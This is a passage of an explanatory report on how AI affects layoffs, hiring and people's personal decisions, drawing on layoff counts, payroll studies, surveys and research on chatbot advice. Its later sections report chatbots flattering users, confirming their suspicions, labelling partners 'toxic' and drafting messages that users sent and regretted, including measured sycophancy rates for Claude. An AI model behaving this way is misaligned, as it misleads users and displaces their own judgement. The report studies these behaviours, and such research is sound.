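AI's share rose so steeply partly because employers announced fewer other cuts. All announced cuts fell by 41 percent, from 1,170,821 in the first 11 months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same months of 2026. Much of that fall was unrelated to business, because the 2025 total included 314,729 cuts that followed from the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, either directly or through lost federal funding. Without those cuts, the total still fell by at least 19 percent, so AI cuts multiplied while employers announced fewer cuts overall.

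The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, about 8,700 from August through October, and 20,992 in November. October's figure was below 1,320, or roughly a thirtieth of May's. A few large companies account for much of any month's total, so the count rises and falls with when they publish their plans, and a drop doesn't show that language models became less useful.

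Even the total for the year is small compared with ordinary turnover. It averages about 13,000 job cuts a month, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month of 2025. Most of those are never publicly announced, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

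### When does a job cut count as AI?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas classifies job cuts by the employer's own explanation. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) on the July figures lists Visa's cuts under AI, because Visa said it would cut 7 percent of its staff in an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape the work. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, was harder to classify. It eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, which under its contract would require the hospital to meet union leaders. The hospital called that description misleading. Challenger put the 12 posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". That category contained 20,219 cuts in 2025, and counting them as AI cuts would have raised that year's AI total by more than a third.

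Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Attributing a layoff to new technology sounds better to investors than attributing it to hiring too many people. Ben May of Oxford Economics, a research firm, suspects that some companies are doing this, according to CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*. Investors can reward even a distant connection with AI. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600 percent after it announced a move to AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026).

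Employers also have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, says that naming AI can drive away current and prospective employees, and he expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation develops. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in 2025 that AI agents would reduce the number of office jobs over the next few years. But when Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026, its memo to employees didn't explicitly mention its use of AI.

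A company can also shrink without announcing anything. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks and a fifth of them leave each year. If it stops replacing them because a model drafts their letters, it will have 80 clerks after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three. The firm will have nearly halved the department without a layoff, and none of the lost jobs will appear in the count of announced cuts.

### Work already automated, planned savings and money for AI

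Some of the company statements describe work that machines already do, others describe savings that management hopes to make, and others describe a decision to spend less on people and more on AI.

Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, announced in February 2026 that it would cut its staff from around 10,000 to 6,000. In his letter to shareholders, Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building, can do more and do it better". This is a forecast about tools that Block had not finished building. The claim would be more convincing if Block had published which tasks the 4,000 people did and how much of that work its tools had taken over. Overhiring is another possible reason for the cut. According to its annual reports, Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023, so with 6,000 it would still be about 50% larger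 than before the pandemic.

Pinterest presented its layoffs as a way to move resources into its AI systems. In a case like this, the company needs the money that paid the staff, but does not necessarily need their work done. Andy Challenger says that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs in such cuts, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. A company that cuts its marketing staff to buy computing power may do less marketing without delegating any of it to a model.

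There is better evidence of automation at Procter & Gamble, but most of it doesn't concern language models. In November 2026 the company announced that it would reduce its product-supply workforce, including contractors, by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Stockman's *Procter & Gamble to increase factory shifts without humans to cut costs* puts that workforce at roughly 65,000, so the plan would remove about 13,000 to 19,500 jobs. Production lines at 15 of the company's sites can already run for hours with nobody present, and robots work in its warehouses and at its loading docks. At its Gillette plant in Berlin, the night shift has run without technicians since 2024. None of this requires a language model, although the workforce also includes planners and buyers, whose work a model could help with.

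Unattended shifts, automation and digital systems helped P&G save $2.8 billion in fiscal 2026, according to People Matters' *P&G plans to cut 20-30% of supply-chain workforce as factory automation expands*, and the company hopes to save up to $10 billion between fiscal 2027 and 2030. A spokesperson told Stockman that the job cuts had been under way for a few years.

Procter & Gamble's plan may explain much of AI's return to the layoff figures in November. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%*. The plan is about that size and probably accounts for most of them. Challenger, Gray & Christmas's totals don't show whether it recorded the plan under AI. If it did, more than half of November's AI cuts came from one company's factories and supply chain,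 spread over four years. Andy Challenger did say that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying "AI and automation" to long-term plans.

In June 2025 Procter & Gamble said it would cut up to 7,000 office jobs, about 15 percent of its workforce outside manufacturing. WVXU's *P&G to cut 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs globally* (2025) reports that the company cited tariffs and slow growth, and mentioned "digitization and automation" only as one way to make teams smaller. Office work is much closer than factory work to what language models do, yet AI was not among the main reasons the company gave.

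### What employment records show

Payroll records show who has a job, regardless of how employers explain their staffing decisions. The best-known study of these records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used monthly data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, then tracked employment by age group from before ChatGPT's release to July 2025.

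Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6 percent from late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent. Because a shrinking technology company might cut all kinds of jobs at once, a second analysis compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. It found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to that of young workers in the least exposed.

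A relative decline can occur without a fall in the number of jobs. If a firm starts with 100 young staff in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and the first group falls to 80 while the second falls to 92, the relative decline is 13 percent, because 80 is 13 percent below 92. The relative decline is also 13 percent if the first group stays at 100 and the second grows to 115.

In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The gap has lasted, but the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

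*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) compares employment at firms that adopted generative AI with employment at other firms, using résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The fall came mainly from slower hiring rather than more departures. The comparison can't prove that AI caused the fall, because firms that advertise for AI specialists may differ from others in many ways. For example, they may have hired too many juniors during the pandemic.

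In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week, so an employer would have to combine the savings of about 33 users to do without one of them.

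*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the mix of occupations across the American economy had shifted since ChatGPT's release. The mix had changed only slightly faster than it did in the early years of the internet, and some of the shift began before ChatGPT. This economy-wide measure would miss a sharp fall in employment among young developers, because they are a tiny part of the workforce.

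More recent figures are mixed. Technology and finance were losing 28,000 jobs a month by the summer of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI's Impact* (2026), but total American employment grew by 172,000 in May. In October, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, said about AI replacing workers en masse that "we are not seeing that in the labor data", according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

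### Why the studies disagree

The Danish and American results could both be right. Suppose a firm has 20 accountants who use a chatbot and 20 who don't, and it decides not to hire any graduates this year. Neither group's pay or hours change, so a comparison between them shows no effect. The graduates the firm would have hired are in neither group, but a study that counts all young workers in an occupation can detect their absence.

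Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect that reaches both. If chatbots push down accountants' fees across the profession, for example, accountants who don't use them earn less too. Denmark may also differ from the United States, and the Danish data end in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

The main weakness of the American evidence is timing. The gap between young workers in exposed jobs and those in other jobs began to open in late 2022, when hardly any firms were making serious use of language models. Even in early 2024, only 4.6 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Interest rates had been rising since March 2022 and technology companies were ending a hiring boom, both of which could have contributed to the gap. Comparing jobs within a firm controls for shocks that affect all of its jobs equally, but not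 for those that affect young programmers everywhere.

Remote work could also have reduced the hiring of beginners. People new to a job learn a lot from colleagues who sit nearby, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced people. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) found that software engineers who shared a building with their whole team got more comments on their code than those whose team was split between buildings. This advantage largely disappeared when the pandemic sent everybody home. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs most exposed to language models and the jobs people can do from home are both mostly done at a screen.

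To test whether remote work explains the decline among young workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen left out occupations that people can do remotely. The decline remained, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the test relies on jobs that are exposed to language models and must be done on site, which may not be typical of office work. A more decisive test would compare firms that brought staff back to the office with similar firms that didn't, to see whether beginners' jobs recovered in the first group.

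The gap's growth since 2022 suggests that AI is part of the cause. An effect of AI should grow as models improve and more firms adopt them. If high interest rates or the end of a hiring boom were the only causes, young workers' prospects should have begun to recover as firms adjusted.

### Do firms hire people back?

Surveys about regret over AI layoffs usually come from companies that sell something to employers. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 senior decision-makers by Orgvue, which makes workforce-planning software, 39 percent said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55 percent, or about 21 percent of everyone surveyed, admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. The wording doesn't specify what went wrong, so an executive who dismissed the wrong people or paid too much in severance could agree without wanting anybody back. Orgvue also benefits from the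 finding, because its software is meant to help firms avoid such mistakes.

Personnel records are a better guide because they show what firms did. Visier, which sells software for analysing such records, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and told Axios in 2025 that about 5.3 percent of laid-off employees had returned to the same employer. That figure covers layoffs for any reason, so it can't show how often firms reversed a decision about AI. It also doesn't count cases where a firm filled the old job with somebody new, perhaps abroad or on lower pay.

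Firms can reverse job cuts most easily before the staff leave, as the Commonwealth Bank did when it withdrew its cuts. Firms that slowed hiring without dismissing anyone have less to reverse. They can recruit graduates again next year, but they will still lack people with two or three years' experience, and they can't hire many of them if their competitors also stopped training beginners.

### Fewer hires, fewer staff and fewer human decisions

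A drop in headcount is a poor measure of how much work a firm has delegated. Andy Challenger describes a large company where an AI system answers employees' questions about benefits and the staff handbook, and human resources staff now have longer conversations with employees about their careers. The company has delegated thousands of small answers a year, possibly without cutting any jobs. At the software firm that He and colleagues followed, more people reviewed code than before, but they checked a smaller share of the changes.

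Firms also cut jobs without handing the work to a model. If Pinterest drops a project to pay for AI, it employs fewer people, but no model has taken over their decisions. In a count of layoffs, this would look like stronger evidence of replacement than the handbook system, although only the handbook system does work that people used to do.

Each change matters differently for the disempowerment scenarios. Slower hiring mainly hurts people trying to enter an occupation, who have no job to strike from and often no union. Cutting existing staff weakens workers' leverage more directly, but it is more visible and a union can fight it, as the nurses at Montefiore did. When a firm keeps its staff but has them decide less, nobody loses a job or wages, so the change won't show up in layoff announcements or payroll records.

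## Which personal decisions do people take to chatbots, and do they follow the advice?

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health questions, and fewer use them for emotional support. People also ask about careers, relationships and money. In a large British trial, three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice, but so did six in ten of those who had only chatted about a hobby. The evidence on such decisions comes from chat transcripts, surveys and experiments, because they don't appear in payroll records or code repositories.

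### What people ask Claude about their own lives

The most detailed record of these requests is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company drew a random sample of 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users, which left about 639,000. It then used a Claude model to pick out about 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

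"Should I take this job?" would count as such a request, but "What do nurses earn?" or a question about whether nursing is a good career in general would not. Excluding questions about facts and general opinions separates people who want a view on their own choice from those who use Claude to look things up. But the 6 percent also excludes cases where a fact alone settles the choice, as when someone learns that her medicine reacts badly with alcohol and skips a party.

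Health and wellness made up 27 percent of the requests, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. The rest concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. Some people asked about serious matters, such as medicine doses, baby care or credit card debt.

In 22 percent of cases, people mentioned that they had also sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share may be higher, because few people list everyone they have talked to when they ask a question. The transcripts can't show whom people would have asked without Claude, or what they did afterwards.

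### How often does Claude tell people what they want to hear?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when frankness would help them more. For example, a user describes a quarrel with her partner, and the model says the partner is "definitely gaslighting" her after hearing only her side. Anthropic used a classifier to judge whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

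By this test, Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, including 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were far more common than spiritual ones. They made up 12 percent of the total but about a third of the sycophantic cases.

Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pressure from users. They pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of these conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. If these rates also apply to relationship conversations, the additional pushback would raise their sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point (6 percent of conversations times 9 points). One-sided accounts, which Anthropic also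 mentions, may matter more.

The company then wrote artificial relationship conversations based on these patterns and used them to train newer models. It tested these models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This test is hard because models tend to stay consistent with replies they appear to have written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and the rate also fell in other domains.

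The test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, so it doesn't show how often the new models are sycophantic in ordinary use. Anthropic changed many other things between versions and acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training data contributed. A Claude model graded the answers, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset by hand.

The measured rate of sycophancy depends heavily on how it is defined. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, counted how often an adviser explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the other person was doing. ChatGPT did so in 87 percent of conversations and human advisers in 47 percent. Affirming a sensible plan does no harm, so neither figure is a rate of bad advice. The human figure is still a useful baseline, which Anthropic's study lacks, because it shows that people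 also often agree with those who ask them for advice.

### How many people ask for advice?

Surveys count people instead of conversations, so their figures can be much higher than Anthropic's 6 percent. Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot, and 34 of them ask about their health in one of those conversations. The survey figure would be 34 percent, but a sample of one conversation per person would probably include about two conversations about health.

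Several surveys used samples meant to represent the whole population. For the Pew Research Center, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers the previous autumn for *How Teens Use and View AI*. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March.

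| What people use chatbots for | Group | Share of group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of eight health purposes | US adults | 34% | Kikuchi and colleagues |
| Physical or mental health advice in the past year | US adults | 32% | KFF |
| Medical advice | US adults | 20% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Mental health advice in the past year | US adults | 16% | KFF |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | US adults | 15% | Kikuchi and colleagues |
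| Emotional support or advice | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| Emotional support or advice | US adults | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Companionship | US adults | 4% | Gottfried and colleagues |

The health figures probably differ mainly because of wording. Someone who has a chatbot explain a blood test may not call that "medical advice", but Kikuchi and colleagues included that use among their eight purposes. Using a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor is closest to delegating a decision, but even then the chatbot may be only one of several influences.

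Most people who use chatbots for health information don't use them often. In an October 2025 Pew survey, 22 percent of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 85 percent who got it from doctors and other providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. Seven percent of adults got it from chatbots often or extremely often, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*.

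Emotional support is a less common use, except among the young. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the share for that age group is twice the 10 percent average for all American adults. *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* describes a survey of more than 2,000 British adults by the UK government's AI Security Institute. One in three had used AI for these purposes, but only one in 25 did so every day, equivalent to about 2 million British adults. The survey included casual conversation and voice assistants such as Alexa, so its one-in-three figure isn't comparable with the American 10 percent.

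Voters can use chatbots to learn about politics without asking how to vote. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13 percent of American adults get news from chatbots. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots improved people's political knowledge as much as their own internet searches did (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). The result supports using a chatbot to look up what a party proposes, but it doesn't show how many people let a chatbot choose their candidate.

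Only one of these polls covers decisions made on a chatbot's word alone. According to Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), 18 percent of people in Britain and 40 percent of Generation Z had made a personal decision this way. Uswitch is a price-comparison company that used the poll to publicise its own tips on chatbots. A "personal decision" could also be anything from a haircut to a divorce, so the figure is weak evidence that people delegate important choices.

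### Do people act on the advice?

The best evidence on whether people follow such advice comes from a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2025. The trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of British adults. Each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, then chatted with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

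The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. One comparison group talked about a hobby or interest instead of a problem. The other eight discussed their chosen topic with different versions of the chatbot. The chatbot's instructions either emphasised safety or didn't, and asked for either specific actions or general advice. In four of these eight groups, the chatbot also received personal information about the participant.

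Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of the participants answered a second survey. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. Access to personal information raised the share in the personal-problem group from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, but the other instructions made no clear difference.

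The hobby group shows how readily people say they followed a chatbot's suggestions when little is at stake, so the difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what was special about personal advice than the 75.6 percent. The researchers also couldn't check what anybody had done. Someone who received ten suggestions and tried one could reasonably say she had followed the advice.

More than 60 percent of participants followed advice with high or very high stakes. A model rated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the main recommendation was. Participants were not clearly less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, but the estimates leaned that way, so a modest decline is possible. Those who described their problem as very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, though 62 percent still did.

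Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. That would be dangerous if the advice were bad, but high-stakes advice, such as to leave a violent partner, may be right. Unlike Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, the trial couldn't compare how often people followed good and bad advice, because a filter replaced responses it flagged as harmful before participants saw them.

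The advice did not make people happier in the long run than talking about a hobby did. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of wellbeing into one score. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but by the second survey there was no difference. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial had no group that talked to a friend, a professional or nobody, so it can't compare the chatbot with those alternatives.

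### When advice leaves the decision unchanged

Maier and colleagues measured a decision directly instead of asking people to recall one. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them decide in advance how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
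| ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

These differences could easily be due to chance, although participants rated ChatGPT considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect, such as ChatGPT lowering donations by up to £10 compared with no advice.

ChatGPT may have had little effect because it adapted to the people it was advising, as Maier and colleagues think it did. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount in a conversation, it averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A sycophantic adviser may therefore change fewer decisions than a frank one, though it could still make people surer of a bad decision, a possibility that experiments on flattering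 advice have tested.

People may also have firmer views about charity than about a worrying symptom or a career change. In this experiment, what participants intended to give before the chat strongly predicted what they gave afterwards. Participants in the British trial brought problems they wanted help with, so the chatbot could influence them more easily.

Repeated conversations may increase that influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants became slightly more willing to take its advice with each session, whether or not it had personal information about them. In two of the three groups, they also felt less comfortable afterwards asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot drew on a detailed questionnaire, did not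 show this decline.

The study comes from Google DeepMind, which develops chatbots. It had no comparison group without a chatbot, so thinking about relationships every day could have caused some of these changes. Willingness to take advice is also weaker evidence that people follow it than a changed decision would be.

### Advice for people who can't see a professional

A chatbot costs little and is available at night, which matters to people who can't get professional help. Anthropic found users telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. In the KFF poll, 19 percent of those who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, compared with 32 percent of users with household incomes below $40,000. The 19 percent amounts to about 6 percent of all adults. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults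 to seek mental health advice from AI (30 percent compared with 14 percent).

Some people who use chatbots to save money on health advice have other options. In a Gallup survey, 27 percent of recent users said they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, while 14 percent said they couldn't, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026). PBS reports that about four in ten wanted help outside normal business hours, and roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 48 percent of richer people used chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of poorer people, so chatbots reach a smaller share of those who might most need cheap advice.

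Many people use a chatbot alongside a doctor. KFF found that 58 percent of those who sought physical health advice from AI followed up with a provider, as did 42 percent of those who sought mental health advice. About 12 percent of all adults asked AI about their physical health and didn't follow up. Many of them may have had a cold and not needed a provider, but the poll doesn't show how many had something more serious.

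In a trial of medical advice, nearly 1,300 online participants read cases written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and had to identify the condition and decide what to do (University of Oxford, 2026). According to the Oxford Internet Institute, those who used language models did no better than those who used traditional methods, although the models excel at standard tests of medical knowledge. One likely reason is that exam questions supply the relevant facts, which patients may not know to mention. The participants weren't ill themselves, and newer models may do better.

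Obviously harmful advice seems to be rare in ordinary conversations. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, only 0.09 percent of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. At the same rate, about 96,000 people would see potentially harmful advice in 10 million such conversations. This estimate is uncertain because the experts whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed about what was harmful. The trial also covered single conversations with the general public, so it provides little evidence about people in a crisis or those who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

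The main danger for someone who could see a doctor is that a reassuring answer delays the visit. People who can't see one may otherwise have only a web search or no advice at all, so a chatbot just has to be better than that. But they are also the least likely to have a professional correct the chatbot's mistakes, and they can't easily judge the advice themselves. Only 5 percent of the health users in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey found chatbots' information unhelpful, but a wrong answer can seem as helpful as a right one until the illness gets worse.

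## When does a chatbot's advice replace a person's own judgement?

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice may still be using her own judgement, just as she might when following an accountant's. The advice has replaced her judgement if it leaves her with false beliefs, or with choices that don't reflect what she cares about. Researchers looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that each type of risk they rated was severe in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Milder effects are easy to produce in experiments, where a single flattering reply made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel.

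### Beliefs, values and actions

Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote the study of Claude, *Who's in Charge?*, with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the study, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The study defines values as lasting principles rather than passing preferences.

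Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince him that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might get the facts right but push him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Or he might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and have the chatbot write his public comment. If the comment doesn't express his position, submitting it doesn't fit his values.

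Deferring to a chatbot or losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because neither necessarily leads to any of these three problems. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and can go where she wants. The loss would matter if she needed the skill to understand her situation or to act on her values.

The definition also does not cover power over the wider world. A clerk who loses her job to a model may understand her situation perfectly, so gradual disempowerment could happen without situational disempowerment.

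A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. Doctors also have the potential to disempower patients, because they shape what patients believe about their illnesses and control their prescriptions. A doctor actually disempowers a patient only by misleading him or steering him away from what he considers best for himself.

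### How often Claude conversations carry the risk

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risk to a user's beliefs was mild if Claude failed to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot. For actions, a mild case was a user asking whether to send an email now or tomorrow, and a severe case was a user handing over decisions across many parts of life.

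Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Type of risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that aren't one's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that don't fit one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues estimate absolute numbers by assuming a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider conservative given the size of ChatGPT. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 conversations a day would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. Over a year, these could involve anywhere from 76,000 people, if the same people came back every day, to almost 28 million, if each person had only one such conversation. ChatGPT's rates may differ from Claude's, because the two behave differently and attract different users.

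Small rating errors could change the severe figures a lot. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but moderate and severe are one level apart. Moderate risks to beliefs are about five times as common as severe ones, so if Opus wrongly rated one moderate case in ten as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe figure. It could also have rated some severe cases as moderate.

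The risk depends heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some type, compared with about 5 percent each for health and wellness and for society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which came up in about 40 percent of all conversations.

In the conversations that put users' beliefs at risk, Claude endorsed existing suspicions more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. For example, it agreed that users' colleagues were conspiring against them. When value judgements were at risk, it typically judged people's characters, such as by calling a partner "toxic". When actions were at risk, it often wrote complete messages that users appeared to send unchanged, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Users usually asked for such answers and seldom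 objected to them. Anthropic therefore considers making Claude less sycophantic necessary but not sufficient; a frank chatbot could still write all of a user's messages to her husband.

Risk was higher when users treated Claude as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it in daily life, or were vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations and severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200. Part of the link may come from the method, since the same model rated both the circumstances and the risk from the same transcript. The ratings of authority were particularly rough. Among 539 conversations that Opus flagged for treating Claude as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse, in which users made the AI call them "Master".

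### Signs of actual harm

Opus also checked the conversations with at least a moderate risk for signs that the harm had happened. It found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of all conversations, or about one in ten of those with at least a moderate risk of false beliefs. It found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of all conversations, or about one in fifty of those with at least a moderate risk to actions.

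When the harm was an action, users often revealed it by expressing regret. They sent Claude's drafts to romantic interests, former partners or relatives, then came back to write things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users with false beliefs kept them and expressed no regret, though some had lost money or damaged relationships. Regret is therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, the more common of the two harms.

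Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never mention it to Claude. They found no clear case in this sample of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't her own. Such a change would be hard to see in a single transcript, and the user might not notice it for years.

### Did the risk grow during 2025?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with at least moderate risk rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

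People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 400 of them because Claude got something plainly wrong, and 20 of the 1,000 carry a risk of disempowerment. If Claude makes fewer obvious mistakes a year later and 300 of those complaints disappear, 20 equally risky conversations would make up 2.9 percent of the total instead of 2 percent.

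A shift towards riskier topics can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also increased within the six riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause.

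### Why good ratings can be misleading

For all three types of risk, users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't hers, but stayed above average when she had adopted a false belief. These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

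The pattern matters because companies train chatbots partly on what people like. They build a preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations in which a user invited the chatbot to take over, for instance by asking what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from progressively larger sets of them.

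The share of disempowering answers among the preference model's top choices hardly changed as the sets grew. It would have risen if the preference model had favoured such answers and fallen if it had penalised them, so the model neither amplified users' apparent taste for them nor corrected it. However, the model that classified the answers was inconsistent. It sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

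### Experiments with flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects people's judgement in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum, as the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each read a model's reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions, quoted in the study's 2025 preprint, had the chatbot treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

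Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. For each rating, the table shows the average after a flattering reply minus the average after a critical one.

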